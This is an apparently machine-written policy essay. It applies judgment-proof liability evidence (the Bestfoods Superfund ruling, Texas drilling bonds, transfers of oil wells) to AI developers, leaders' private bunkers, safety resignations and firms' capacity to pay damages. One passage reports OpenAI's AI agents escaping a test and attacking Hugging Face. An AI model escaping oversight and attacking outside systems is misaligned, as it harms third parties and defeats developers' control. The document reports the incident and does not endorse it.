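Limited liability protects companies as well as people. If a chemical company's subsidiary goes bankrupt and leaves a poisoned site behind, the parent usually loses only what it invested. Shavell's judgment-proof theory predicts that such a subsidiary will take less care than a company that could pay for the damage. Economists have tested this prediction in industries where a court or legislature suddenly changed how much of the damages companies could avoid paying.

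### A ruling that protected parent companies

Superfund, an American law passed in 1980, makes the owners or operators of a toxic site pay to clean it up, even after the site has closed. A clean-up costs $43 million on average, and some cost far more. The Environmental Protection Agency claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical and $3.6 billion from Asarco, but both companies filed for bankruptcy and the agency recovered only a fraction.

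Before 1998, whether a parent company had to pay for an insolvent subsidiary's pollution depended on where the plant was. In some regions, federal courts made the parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Elsewhere, the parent usually paid only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that parents had to pay only if they had abused the corporate form or run the polluting plant themselves. The ruling gave parents new protection in the regions that had used the broader tests and changed little elsewhere.

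In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) used the ruling to study plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies between 1994 and 2003. They compared plants in the two groups of regions before and after the ruling, controlling for changes that affected all of a parent's plants or all users of a chemical.

In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic releases into the ground by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. At plants with publicly traded parents, the increase was about 17 percent. Plants in the same regions that had no parent company showed no increase, so a local boom or a change in attitudes to pollution probably doesn't explain the rise. Releases of chemicals known to harm people rose about as much as releases of other chemicals.

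Output and employment at the plants hardly changed, so the extra pollution did not come from higher production. The plants reported fewer changes to their production processes that would prevent pollution, such as modified equipment. These changes fell by about 16 percent overall and by up to 35 percent at plants with listed parents. Changes in working practices, such as better maintenance schedules, did not fall. Akey and Appel counted the changes rather than the money spent on them, but process changes often require new equipment, so spending on prevention probably fell too.

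The extra pollution came from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers, a sign of weak finances. This fits the theory, because a solvent subsidiary has to pay for its own clean-up whatever its parent owes. The ruling also seems to have weakened subsidiaries' finances, perhaps because parents kept less money in them. The share with a high-risk credit score rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3 percent.

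Pollution rose at companies whose pay packages gave top executives more to gain from swings in the share price, and did not clearly rise at the others. A company's legal protection may therefore do the most harm when its leaders also profit from risk. Akey and Appel urge caution about this comparison because the plants they compared within these groups also differed in other ways.

### How firm are the pollution figures?

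Nearly 85 percent of the records in Akey and Appel's data showed no release into the ground. To include these zeros, they added one pound to every figure before taking the logarithm. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022) show that estimates made this way have no natural interpretation and can have the wrong sign, so that a decrease appears as an increase.

The figure of 5 to 9 percent is therefore less exact than it looks, but the direction is probably right. Akey and Appel also found, without using logarithms, that a larger share of the plants' total emissions went into the ground. Their finding about prevention does not depend on logarithms either, because it is based only on whether a plant made an improvement.

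A later ruling, in the 2008 Apex Oil case, allows a test in the opposite direction because it stopped companies from using bankruptcy to escape certain clean-up duties. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) explains that the ruling also gave lenders a reason to demand care, because clean-up costs that survived bankruptcy could use up money the lenders hoped to recover. *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities* reports that, after the ruling, financially stressed companies with such duties paid more to borrow, did more to prevent pollution and released less of it.

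Laura Starks, who discussed the study, doubted that the ruling could explain a fall of more than 19 percent in toxic releases among heavy polluters close to bankruptcy. The ruling came during the Great Recession, when struggling companies might have polluted less because they were producing less. The federal government also began pushing to enforce pollution rules in 2009, which would have affected heavy polluters most. The Apex study is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

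### Texas makes drillers buy cover

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it so it doesn't leak methane or contaminate groundwater. Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000. Around 2000, a fifth of the producers in Texas had annual revenue of less than about $27,000, which means many could not have paid to plug even one well. If an operator goes out of business without plugging a well, the well becomes an "orphan" and the state may have to plug it.

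A 2001 Texas law required every drilling operator to post a bond or buy similar cover, so that money would be available if the operator did not pay. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that insurers set their prices based on a driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the rule's effects. The rule applied to each company when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. Companies could not choose their renewal month, so Boomhower could compare the output of companies that already needed a bond with that of similar companies that did not need one yet.

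The rule drove out many small companies. About 10 percent of all companies would have left the industry that year anyway, and the rule added another 5 to 7 percentage points. The share leaving rose from 17 percent the year before to 28 percent among the smallest fifth of companies, but stayed at 7 percent among the largest fifth. Small companies' output also fell by about 5 percent when they became subject to the rule.

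Most of their wells kept operating. The smallest 60 percent of companies gave up 16 percent of their leases that year, compared with 9 percent in nearby years. The increase was larger for their high-quality leases, from about 4 to 13 percent. Production moved mainly to larger companies with better environmental records. Some expensive production ended, but Boomhower thinks its cost to society may have exceeded its benefit.

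The environmental improvements were large:

| Outcome | All companies | Smallest 80% of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Orphan wells per lease, among companies leaving the industry | Down 65% | Down 76% |
| Violations of water-protection rules per lease | Down 25% | Down 33% |
| Blowouts per active drilling rig | Down 69% | No separate figure |

Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, are the closest thing in these data to a tail risk. The estimate is uncertain because they are rare. Boomhower found that blowouts fell by 51 percent when he used Louisiana as a comparison, but the data are consistent with a fall of anywhere from about 5 percent to almost 100 percent.

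### Did drillers become more careful?

Pollution could have fallen because the worst companies left or because the others took more care. According to the American Economic Association's summary, both contributed. The figures for violations and blowouts are adjusted for the amount of activity, so a drop in drilling can't explain them, but a change in which companies were drilling could.

A rough calculation suggests that departures explain only part of the fall in violations. The rule pushed out about 7 percent of the smallest four-fifths of companies. If the companies that left had as many leases as other small companies, their violation rate would have to have been about five times the usual rate for their departure alone to reduce violations by a third. Some of them may have had rates that high, but it seems more likely that many of the companies that stayed also became more careful.

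The two explanations for orphan wells are harder to separate, because Boomhower counted the wells left behind by companies that quit. Bonded companies may have plugged or sold their wells before leaving. Insurers may also have refused to cover the companies most likely to abandon their wells, in which case those companies would have left before the later figures began.

### Passing the hazard to someone smaller

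Companies can also respond to liability by outsourcing dangerous work. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that cause disease many years after exposure. A large company that expects claims over such a hazard has a reason to hand the work to a small company, which may have closed by the time anyone falls ill. In a chapter of the same name, they linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to a rise in the number of small corporations entering risky industries.

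But the number of small companies may have risen because liability raised established companies' costs and gave new ones a chance to compete, rather than because large companies were passing on their hazards. Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, compared American states and found that strict liability made toxic releases less frequent and less severe, after allowing for the possibility that pollution influenced which states adopted the rule. Small companies may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown.

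Oil wells provide more direct evidence because researchers can follow each well from one owner to the next. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) tracked hundreds of thousands of wells in Texas and three other states from 1992 to 2023. Wells that earned little were especially likely to be sold, often to smaller companies. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) reports that five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than unsold idle wells. Wells that large companies sold to small ones were about 9 points less likely to have been plugged than wells that large companies kept.

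The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) notes that small companies may buy old wells because they can run them more cheaply, so these sales do not prove that the sellers wanted to escape the cost of plugging. Even if that is why the wells are sold, they are no more likely to get plugged, and the required bonds are often too small to get an owner to plug a well.

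Wells moved to larger companies when Texas introduced its bond rule, but bonds did not permanently stop companies from abandoning wells. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026) puts the number of orphan wells in the state at more than 12,000 in April 2026, up 37 percent in a year. Another 159,000 wells were inactive, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026), and the campaign group Commission Shift has complained that owners can put off plugging a well by pumping token amounts of oil. In Resources for the Future's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans*, Armitage recommends adequate bonds from the start of a well's life, when the owner can still expect many years of income.

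### From polluters to AI developers

There is good evidence that the chance to escape damages through insolvency makes some companies less careful. Pollution rose when the law gave companies more protection and fell when it gave them less, and the changes were largest among small or financially weak companies. But solvent companies can do great harm too. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, examine DuPont, a large and respected company that released the toxic chemical PFOA for six decades. They argue that lawsuits, regulation and concern for reputation can all fail at once, leaving pollution profitable.

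DuPont may be a better comparison than a small driller for harms that a large AI developer could pay for. But a severe enough AI disaster could cause more damage than any company could pay for, and then the developer would be in the same legal position as a Texas driller who can't afford to plug a well.

A rich AI developer might behave differently from the companies in these studies, many of which were short of money. Akey and Appel suggest that parent companies close to financial distress may have cut prevention to meet more urgent costs. A rich developer doesn't face that pressure, so the studies may overstate how much limited liability alone would affect it. Shavell's theory predicts that even a thriving company will be careless if the possible harm is large enough, but neither the Superfund studies nor the Texas study tests that case well.

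Texas also had thousands of producers, so safer companies could take over from those that left. Only a few companies build frontier AI, and forcing out the poorest would not necessarily leave the safest. Insurers could judge drillers by their past violations, but they have no past catastrophes by which to judge AI developers, which complicates any plan to make developers buy insurance.

AI developers might also find it easy to pass a hazard to another company. An oil company that sells a well no longer earns anything from it, but an AI developer could license a model to a small company for risky work and keep collecting fees. If the small company caused a disaster and went bankrupt, victims would recover little unless they could also sue the developer. Rules that applied only to the company using the model would not cover the developer, which has the money and the most control over how the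 model was built.

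## What AI leaders have said and done about their own safety

Evidence about AI leaders' own safety comes mostly from interviews, whereas oil drillers and bank presidents left well records and balance sheets. A few AI leaders have described shelters, supplies or land in these interviews. Their remarks can help show whether they own private hedges and how much they trust them. But people choose their words when they talk to reporters, and later articles often repeat the same few quotations and attribute a motive to the speaker.

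### Altman's supplies and basements

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said more about his preparations than any other AI leader. The New Yorker profiled him in October 2016, when he was president of Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, and ran the newly founded OpenAI with Elon Musk. In the profile, quoted by SFist (2016), Altman said he had guns, gold, antibiotics, batteries, water, Israeli army gas masks and potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radioactive fallout. He also had "a big patch of land in Big Sur I can fly to." His backup plan in a pandemic was to fly with the investor Peter Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand.

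Altman said his friends talked about the end of the world when they were drunk. Their favourite scenarios were an engineered virus, an attack by AI, and nuclear war over scarce resources. He dwelt on the virus because a Dutch laboratory had made bird flu far more contagious five years earlier. But Harrison Dupré describes Altman's stockpile as something he could turn to in an "AI-inflicted armageddon," leaving out the virus and nuclear war.

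He soon played down his preparations in an email to Business Insider. He wrote that Big Sur was his favourite place anyway, that the gear appealed to "little boy survival fantasies," and that he never expected to use it. He added that most of his friends didn't think the world would end, but saw "some tiny amount of tail risk worth planning for."

At a Wall Street Journal conference in October 2023, an interviewer asked Altman whether AI worried him enough to have a bunker. Business Insider reported that he said he had "structures" but wouldn't call them a bunker, and added, "None of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

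He gave more detail in July 2025 while discussing the danger of war on a podcast with the comedian Theo Von. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI CEO reveals his safety plan amid 'people dropping bombs again'*, he described "underground concrete, heavy reinforcement basements" and again avoided the word "bunker". He added that he had been thinking he should "really do a good version" of one (Republic World, 2025).

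Taken at face value, these remarks suggest that Altman expects little from his hedges. He thinks they would be useless if AGI went wrong, and he presumably doesn't think he has a good bunker, since he wants to build one. He had an obvious reason to dismiss his hedges in 2023, because the head of an AI company would cause outrage by claiming to be safe from his own product. But he was just as dismissive in 2016, when OpenAI was a small non-profit and that reason was much weaker.

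The basements could also protect against more ordinary threats. Attackers hit Altman's home twice in two days in 2026, first with a Molotov cocktail and then with gunfire, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman totally gets it* (2026). He had described the basements months earlier, so these attacks can't explain why he had them, but a famous executive might want a strong room for personal security even without expecting the end of civilisation.

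### A bunker before AGI

Ilya Sutskever made the remark that comes closest to the claim about hedges. In 2023, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist, he told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." He assured them that going in would be optional. People who were present described this to the journalist Karen Hao for her book *Empire of AI*. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) relay the account in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*. Neither Sutskever nor OpenAI answered their request for comment.

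Sutskever's stated reason was that governments everywhere would want AGI because it would be so powerful, and the scientists who built it would need protection. He was therefore worried about what people would do to get a working AGI, and the reported explanation doesn't mention the system itself going wrong.

His sentence puts the bunker before the release, so it could be read as meaning that he would release the technology once his own people were safe, which is the behaviour that critics of private hedges fear. But his next actions don't look careless. According to Hao's book, he bore much of the responsibility for the board's attempt to remove Altman that November. He later left, as did many safety researchers who thought OpenAI no longer cared enough about keeping AI in line with human interests. The bunker was only a proposal, as the Chinese business site Huxiu notes in *一边造AI，一边挖地堡，硅谷精英们在怕什么*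 (2026).

Early Anthropic staff discussed buying remote land with an AI disaster specifically in mind, but later reports have exaggerated the story. The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026) refers in its headline to tech workers buying bunkers, but its text describes Anthropic employees only as "scouting remote properties." Both that article and a more modest account in Vesti.az rely on The Wall Street Journal.

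The Korea Daily also describes a more ambitious plan, revealed in court filings from 2023. Foundations linked to FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange whose founder put $500 million into Anthropic, had discussed buying the Pacific island of Nauru. They wanted shelters there for a catastrophe that killed between 50 and 99.99 percent of humanity. They never went ahead, but shelters could make the most difference in disasters of about that severity.

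### Zuckerberg, Thiel and Hoffman

Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta trains large AI models, has a much more elaborate refuge. In December 2023, Wired reported that he was building a roughly $270 million compound on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. Fortune (2024) summarises the plans, which included an underground shelter of more than 5,000 square feet with its own energy and food supplies, an escape hatch and what looked like a blast-resistant door. When Bloomberg asked if this was a doomsday bunker, Zuckerberg said no, describing it as "just like a little shelter" and "like a basement" without naming any danger it was for.

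RTÉ reports that Thiel told Altman of a plan to escape to New Zealand by private jet after a major natural disaster or political breakdown. Thiel had become a New Zealand citizen in 2011 after spending only 12 days there, and according to Huxiu he bought 193 hectares near Wanaka in 2015. More recently he has moved to Argentina. Schurter, in *Techmilliardär Peter Thiel flüchtet vor dem Weltuntergang*, treats the move as typical of what very rich nerds do when a mess they made gets out of control, but that is a commentator's judgement. Thiel is an investor and doesn't run a frontier AI developer.

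The best-known figure for how common such plans are is a guess. In 2017, LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman told The New Yorker that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some level of "apocalypse insurance," as domain-b's *Silicon Valley elite preparing for apocalypse* (2017) reports. He didn't survey anyone, and "some level" could mean anything from a bunker to a second home. When Evan Osnos, who wrote the New Yorker article, appeared on Fresh Air's *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday*, the host's opening list of survivalists' fears included politics, water shortages and nuclear war, but not AI. Hoffman, however, said some rich people feared a backlash against Silicon Valley over AI.

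### Would the hedges work against an AI disaster?

Most of these preparations were for something other than AI. Several might still help in an AI disaster, depending on what kind it was:

| Preparation | Danger the person named | AI disaster in which it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's supplies and land | Engineered virus, AI attack, nuclear war | A pandemic that someone started with AI's help |
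| Altman's basements | War | Bombing or riots |
| Sutskever's bunker (proposed) | Governments that wanted AGI | A fight over the technology |
| Zuckerberg's shelter | None | A long power failure |
| Thiel's New Zealand land | Natural disaster, political breakdown | A collapse of public order |
| Anthropic staff's remote land (discussed) | A collapse that AI caused | The same |

Bill Gates told NBC in September 2026 that AI was powerful enough "to cause a billion deaths," because malicious people could use it as a weapon. About seven in eight people would survive a disaster of that size, and someone with antibiotics, a private plane and somewhere remote to land would have better odds than average.

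Altman's 2023 denial doesn't settle the question either. AGI "going wrong" sounds like an AI that nobody can control, which could mean extinction, and a shelter wouldn't help with that. He wasn't talking about an engineered pandemic, the danger he described most fully in 2016 and the one his gas masks and antibiotics suit best.

The reason someone acquired a hedge doesn't matter much either. The New England bank presidents in the 1870s whose wives' money was out of creditors' reach took more risk, even though they hadn't married rich women in order to gamble with deposits. Similarly, a refuge bought for fear of earthquakes could change its owner's decisions about AI. It isn't clear that Altman's hedge came before OpenAI. Fortune (2023) reports that he co-founded the company in 2015 partly out of fear of AI, and he described his supplies a year later.

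The low cost of these hedges is a better reason for doubt. Even the whole Kauai compound would cost only 0.27 percent of a $100 billion fortune, and most of that money buys a pleasant place to live. Hoffman himself compared apocalypse insurance to a safety blanket, according to Business Insider's *Silicon Valley billionaires are preparing for the apocalypse*.

The safety-blanket comparison could support the critics, though, because a blanket calms even a child who knows it is only a blanket. A bunker owner who feels calmer might think about disaster less often, without believing the bunker would work. The Berlin experiments on limited liability give this idea little support, since protection alone barely changed people's estimates of the risk. But those experiments measured beliefs about a grid of dots, not how often people worried.

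### Why leaders say they go ahead

Some leaders' estimates of the danger are too high for a shelter to explain why they keep building. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reports that Musk, who also runs an AI company, has put the chance of doom at 10 to 20 percent, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put it at 10 to 25 percent. In the earlier worked example, a shelter raised the highest risk a selfish leader would accept only from 5 to 8.3 percent. Those numbers were illustrative, but a leader who keeps building at 10 or 20 percent probably expects enormous benefits, or thinks the danger will exist whatever they do. None of these reports mentions Amodei having a shelter.

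AI leaders most commonly defend their work by saying that someone else will build the technology anyway. *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Altman told Von in 2025 that if OpenAI didn't move quickly, somebody else would, and the technology could then slip away from the people most mindful of its effects on society. Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt has argued that even a few months' lead over China could bring "a very, very profound advantage." Company policy can reflect the same reasoning. Huxiu reports that Anthropic once promised to pause training if it couldn't proceed safely, but later rewrote the policy to make the promise depend on whether rivals stop too.

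If leaders go ahead because of the race, they should welcome a rule that slows everyone down. A leader who goes ahead because of a bunker doesn't have that reason to want the rule, since the bunker makes the risk acceptable with or without rivals. In September 2026, Altman and Amodei asked the United Nations Security Council for a US-led coalition to set safety standards, and Altman hinted to Shontell at a pact with other companies to slow down. Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and more than 1,000 researchers had also signed a call for governments to prepare a way to slow AI development.

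These appeals fit the race explanation better than the hedging one, but AI leaders gave up little by making them. The US government rejected the proposal at the United Nations, so nobody has had to slow down because of it. The Obsolete Newsletter, a publication about AI and capitalism, points out that OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the binding safety rules that California came close to passing in 2024. The companies have a partial excuse, since a state law would have done little to restrain Chinese rivals.

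OpenAI has also slowed down on its own. After its AI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Altman told TIME that the company had slowed its most advanced training until it had better safeguards. "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum," he said. The slowdown suggests that OpenAI cares about more than the race, but in the same week it was still about to release its new Astra model.

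Other leaders have said there is little to fear. Zuckerberg called worries about an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos called the idea "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for training large models, compared AI to a microwave oven in 2023 and said he had never once worried about it. Amodei takes the danger much more seriously in *The Adolescence of Technology* but still writes of "overcoming" it. He borrows a question from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence.

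This explanation predicts that a leader's caution will change with news about AI, while the hedging explanation predicts that it will change with the leader's own protection. In 2015 Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. In November 2023 he said he didn't think we would all go extinct and that "it's going to be great," and a blog post he published in September 2024 about AI's future didn't mention extinction. In September 2026 he told Axios, in *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, that "we are just sailing in unknown waters," though he also thought it had "all gone quite well so far."

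Altman had his supplies and land by 2016, so they can't easily explain why he later sounded more optimistic and then more worried again. The attack on Hugging Face explains the last change much better. For the earlier one, The Obsolete Newsletter suggests pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, or an honest change of mind. But outsiders don't know when he built the basements, so some of his protection may have changed over the same years.

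Comparing leaders doesn't support the hedging explanation either. Zuckerberg has the most elaborate shelter and is among the least worried, but Huang is just as unworried and the reports don't mention a shelter for him. Both men profit from AI, and Zuckerberg also had a business reason to play down the danger. According to the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 to ask him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would harm the world.

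The third defence is that the benefits are worth the risk. Schmidt wrote in 2024 that AI might transform human wealth and wellbeing, and that "just that possibility itself demands that we pursue it." In October 2026 Altman told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and wide public access to it, as Slashdot's *Sam Altman* (2026) reports. He meant harms such as hacking and scams. He did not extend this to catastrophic risk or loss of control, according to Sunil's *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’* (2026).

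That line is the opposite of what hedging would predict. A leader who relied on a shelter should be unusually relaxed about large disasters that some people can survive, but no more relaxed than anyone else about scams. Altman says he is relaxed about small harms but won't accept large ones. He told Shontell that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would defy his investors if he had to stop. He hasn't had to so far, so we don't know whether he would.

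A few people may hardly consider what they personally stand to lose. Goldberg (2026), in *Por qué los oligarcas tecnológicos están dispuestos a arriesgar el apocalipsis*, contrasts the warnings about AI with technology magnates' faith in it. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction as "speciesist" and saw superintelligent AI as the next step in evolution. Someone who truly believed that would have no use for a private hedge against catastrophe.

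### The people who left

Several people in the industry gave up well-paid work over safety in 2026. The most prominent was Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who trained new models at Anthropic. He had left OpenAI earlier that year to join Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and he resigned in September, shortly before the company went public. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, he said Anthropic's efforts were earnest but that no company could build AGI responsibly unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down. On social media he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." Fortune (2026) reports that two people still working at Anthropic replied in agreement.

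Later that month Robert O'Callahan left Google DeepMind, where his team aimed to make AI much cheaper and faster. He wrote that he didn't currently think this was good for people. Earlier in the year, a safety researcher had left Anthropic to study poetry, warning that "the world is in peril."

Resigning made these employees hardly any safer, because a single departure barely changes the odds of catastrophe and an AI that killed everyone would kill former employees too. A purely selfish employee would have stayed, collected the pay and perhaps spent some of it on a shelter. So at least some people in these companies care about the consequences for others, or about their own part in them. In the earlier model, even a little concern for others made a shelter almost irrelevant to the decision.

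But the people who resigned weren't running these companies. If the most worried employees keep leaving, people who worry less will make more of the decisions, whether or not they own bunkers. Some worried people stay, such as Pachocki, who remained OpenAI's chief scientist while calling for voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all AI companies (Fortune, 2026). Staying gives him influence that Coxon no longer has, but it also lets him keep his job and any shares that come with it, so his choice is harder to interpret than a resignation.

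None of these accounts describes what hedges the leavers had, so they can't show whether people without hedges are more likely to leave. How much each person gave up is also unknown. Nolan describes a company whose employees are divided between safety beliefs and hopes for the share sale. Coxon had been at Anthropic for less than a year, and someone who had held the company's stock since its early days would have faced a harder choice.

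### How to test the link

Researchers could get better evidence by comparing the dates on AI leaders' property deeds and building permits with how long each company tested its models before release, how many people it assigned to safety, and when it paused training. They can obtain such records, as Wired did when it found the details of Zuckerberg's shelter in planning documents.

If private hedges make AI leaders careless, their companies' testing should get shorter after the leaders' shelters become usable. That date would be more informative than the order date because people order shelters when they are frightened, and fear may also make them more careful at work. The fear may be years old by the time the shelter is finished, so it would be less likely to mask the shelter's effect. This approach is limited because only a handful of people run frontier AI developers, and competition could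 shorten everyone's testing in the same months.

Researchers could also survey thousands of senior staff anonymously. They could ask each person how likely they think a survivable AI disaster and extinction are, how much of their own loss they expect to escape in each, and the highest risk of each at which they would still release a new model. If hedges encourage risk-taking, people who expect to escape more should accept a higher risk of survivable disasters but not of extinction. The answers about extinction would serve as a control, as legislators' daughters did in the conscription study. If well-protected people accepted more of both risks, they would probably just be bolder in general.

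The survey could also include an experiment. Before stating their risk limits, a random half of the participants would read an engineer's frank account of how long a private bunker can keep a family alive. If they then accepted less risk of a survivable disaster than the others, their faith in private protection must have been raising their limits. The experiment would still measure only what participants said they would do, with no rival about to launch and no money at stake.

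## How much AI companies stand to lose in a catastrophe

Nobody has run that survey yet, but AI companies' finances are easier to examine than their leaders' expectations. In December 2025, Trout assessed whether each developer could pay an unexpected bill of $20 billion. He chose that sum because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, not as an estimate of the harm AI might do. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, cover a few billion dollars each, so a company might reach $20 billion by buying several.

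### Who could pay

Using figures from mid-2025, Trout found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay damages from a catastrophe. Each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere, with annual revenue of about $30 million and $100 million, could not. A start-up's assets are mostly software, reputation and its employees' knowledge, which would be hard to sell after a bankruptcy.

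Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Both were losing money, so they would have had to ask investors for more money just after a disaster. He thought Elon Musk's xAI was financially safer, partly because Musk was worth about $374 billion. But limited liability would have allowed Musk to let xAI fail and keep the rest of his fortune, so his wealth would have helped victims only if he chose to rescue the company.

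Anthropic has grown much larger since then. It had $131 billion on hand and revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz's review of the document it published before selling shares to the public (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). At that rate, its annual revenue would be more than 30 times the figure Trout used. The public share sale in November valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). That sale and a private sale to other technology companies raised another $119.5 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026), though some of that may have gone to existing shareholders who were also selling.

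OpenAI is still private, so outsiders know less about its cash. Its revenue is about $50 billion a year, and it has been seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's operating loss for 2025 at $20.9 billion, based on accounts that reached the press. Investors have therefore already financed a loss the size of Trout's bill, but they did so in the hope of future profits, and paying victims would give them much less prospect of those.

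xAI now belongs to Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which raised $85.7 billion in its own share sale in June, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). If xAI is a separate subsidiary, SpaceX might be able to walk away from its debts, as chemical companies did from their insolvent subsidiaries.

The table repeats the test for bills ten and a hundred times as large. The verdicts are rough judgements, and the first and last rows still use Trout's 2025 figures.

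| Developer | Finances | $20 billion | $200 billion | $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions | Yes | Probably, over several years | No |
| Anthropic | $131 billion before its share sale, and up to $119.5 billion more from it | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Raised $85.7 billion in June 2026 | Probably | Unlikely | No |
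| OpenAI | Revenue of about $50 billion a year, with large losses | Probably, with investors' help | Unlikely | No |
| Mistral, Cohere | Revenue of $100 million a year or less | No | No | No |

Anthropic appears able to pay victims $200 billion if no other creditors have claims on it. But Mowshowitz estimates that it has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes one of these contracts, under which Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use a data centre in Memphis. If an accident bankrupted Anthropic when it owed victims $200 billion and suppliers a quarter of the $800 billion, or another $200 billion, the two groups would share at most about $250 billion. Victims would then get no more than 63 cents on the dollar.

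No company could pay $2 trillion. Even a company with revenue of $500 billion a year would need all its revenue for four years, leaving nothing for wages or electricity. The sum also exceeds the $1.1 trillion of spare capital that Trout reports for the whole American property and casualty insurance industry.

### Why a $1.5 trillion company can't pay $1.5 trillion

Most of Anthropic's market value is expected profit rather than money it holds. Its shares rose from roughly $82 to more than $110 in a week around the end of November, which added about half a trillion dollars to its market value without giving the company any more cash.

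The company could try to raise cash by selling new shares. If investors still valued the business at $1.5 trillion, it could raise $200 billion for victims by selling a stake of about 13 percent. But a disaster would probably drive away customers and might lead governments to shut down the company's models. If the business were then worth only $150 billion, the company would owe victims more than the business was worth, and nobody would buy new shares to cover the debt.

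Market value still matters for incentives, because shareholders can lose it even if victims never collect it. If a company worth $1.5 trillion faces a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would wipe it out, its shareholders' expected loss is $15 billion, so they should be willing to spend up to $7.5 billion to halve that chance. They would have far less reason to be careful if they stood to lose only the company's cash.

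If a disaster would do $16 trillion of harm, halving its probability from 1% to 0.5% is worth $80 billion to society, more than ten times what the company's shareholders should be willing to pay for the same reduction.

### How large a disaster?

Trout concluded, to his surprise, that insolvency is not the main reason the largest developers take too little care. He had argued the opposite in earlier work, and the legal scholar Gabriel Weil also treats the judgment-proof problem as the industry's main distortion. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) argues that no single company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. He compares possible AI disasters with Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

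Trout and Friedman disagree mostly about the size of the disaster. Trout is right that the tech giants could pay for a $20 billion disaster, and by now OpenAI and Anthropic probably could too. But no AI company could pay for a $16 trillion disaster, as Friedman argues. Alphabet could probably pay for a disaster as costly as Hurricane Katrina, which falls between the two, but OpenAI probably could not.

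Trout's conclusion also concerns only how much insurance could do to make developers more careful. Adding $20 billion of cover changes very little for a company that already has hundreds of billions to lose, but the company's potential losses may still be too small to make it careful enough about a disaster a hundred times larger.

Trout also makes an argument that applies to disasters of any size. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident, because he thinks other pressures affect them more.

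The pressure he discusses most is the race for customers and for more powerful AI. Competition makes companies fix faults that customers notice, such as chatbots inventing facts. But customers can't easily see which company has done more to prevent a rare disaster, so that work wins few sales. Start-ups also fear that investors will abandon them if they fall behind, which could put them out of business sooner than any accident would.

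Other pressures also discourage caution. Safety research costs a lot upfront, and rivals can often copy the results without paying. An AI accident comparable to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would hurt every developer's reputation, but the company that caused it would bear only part of that damage. Trout also expects young companies to have overconfident founders, who underestimate the risk of rare disasters however much they stand to lose.

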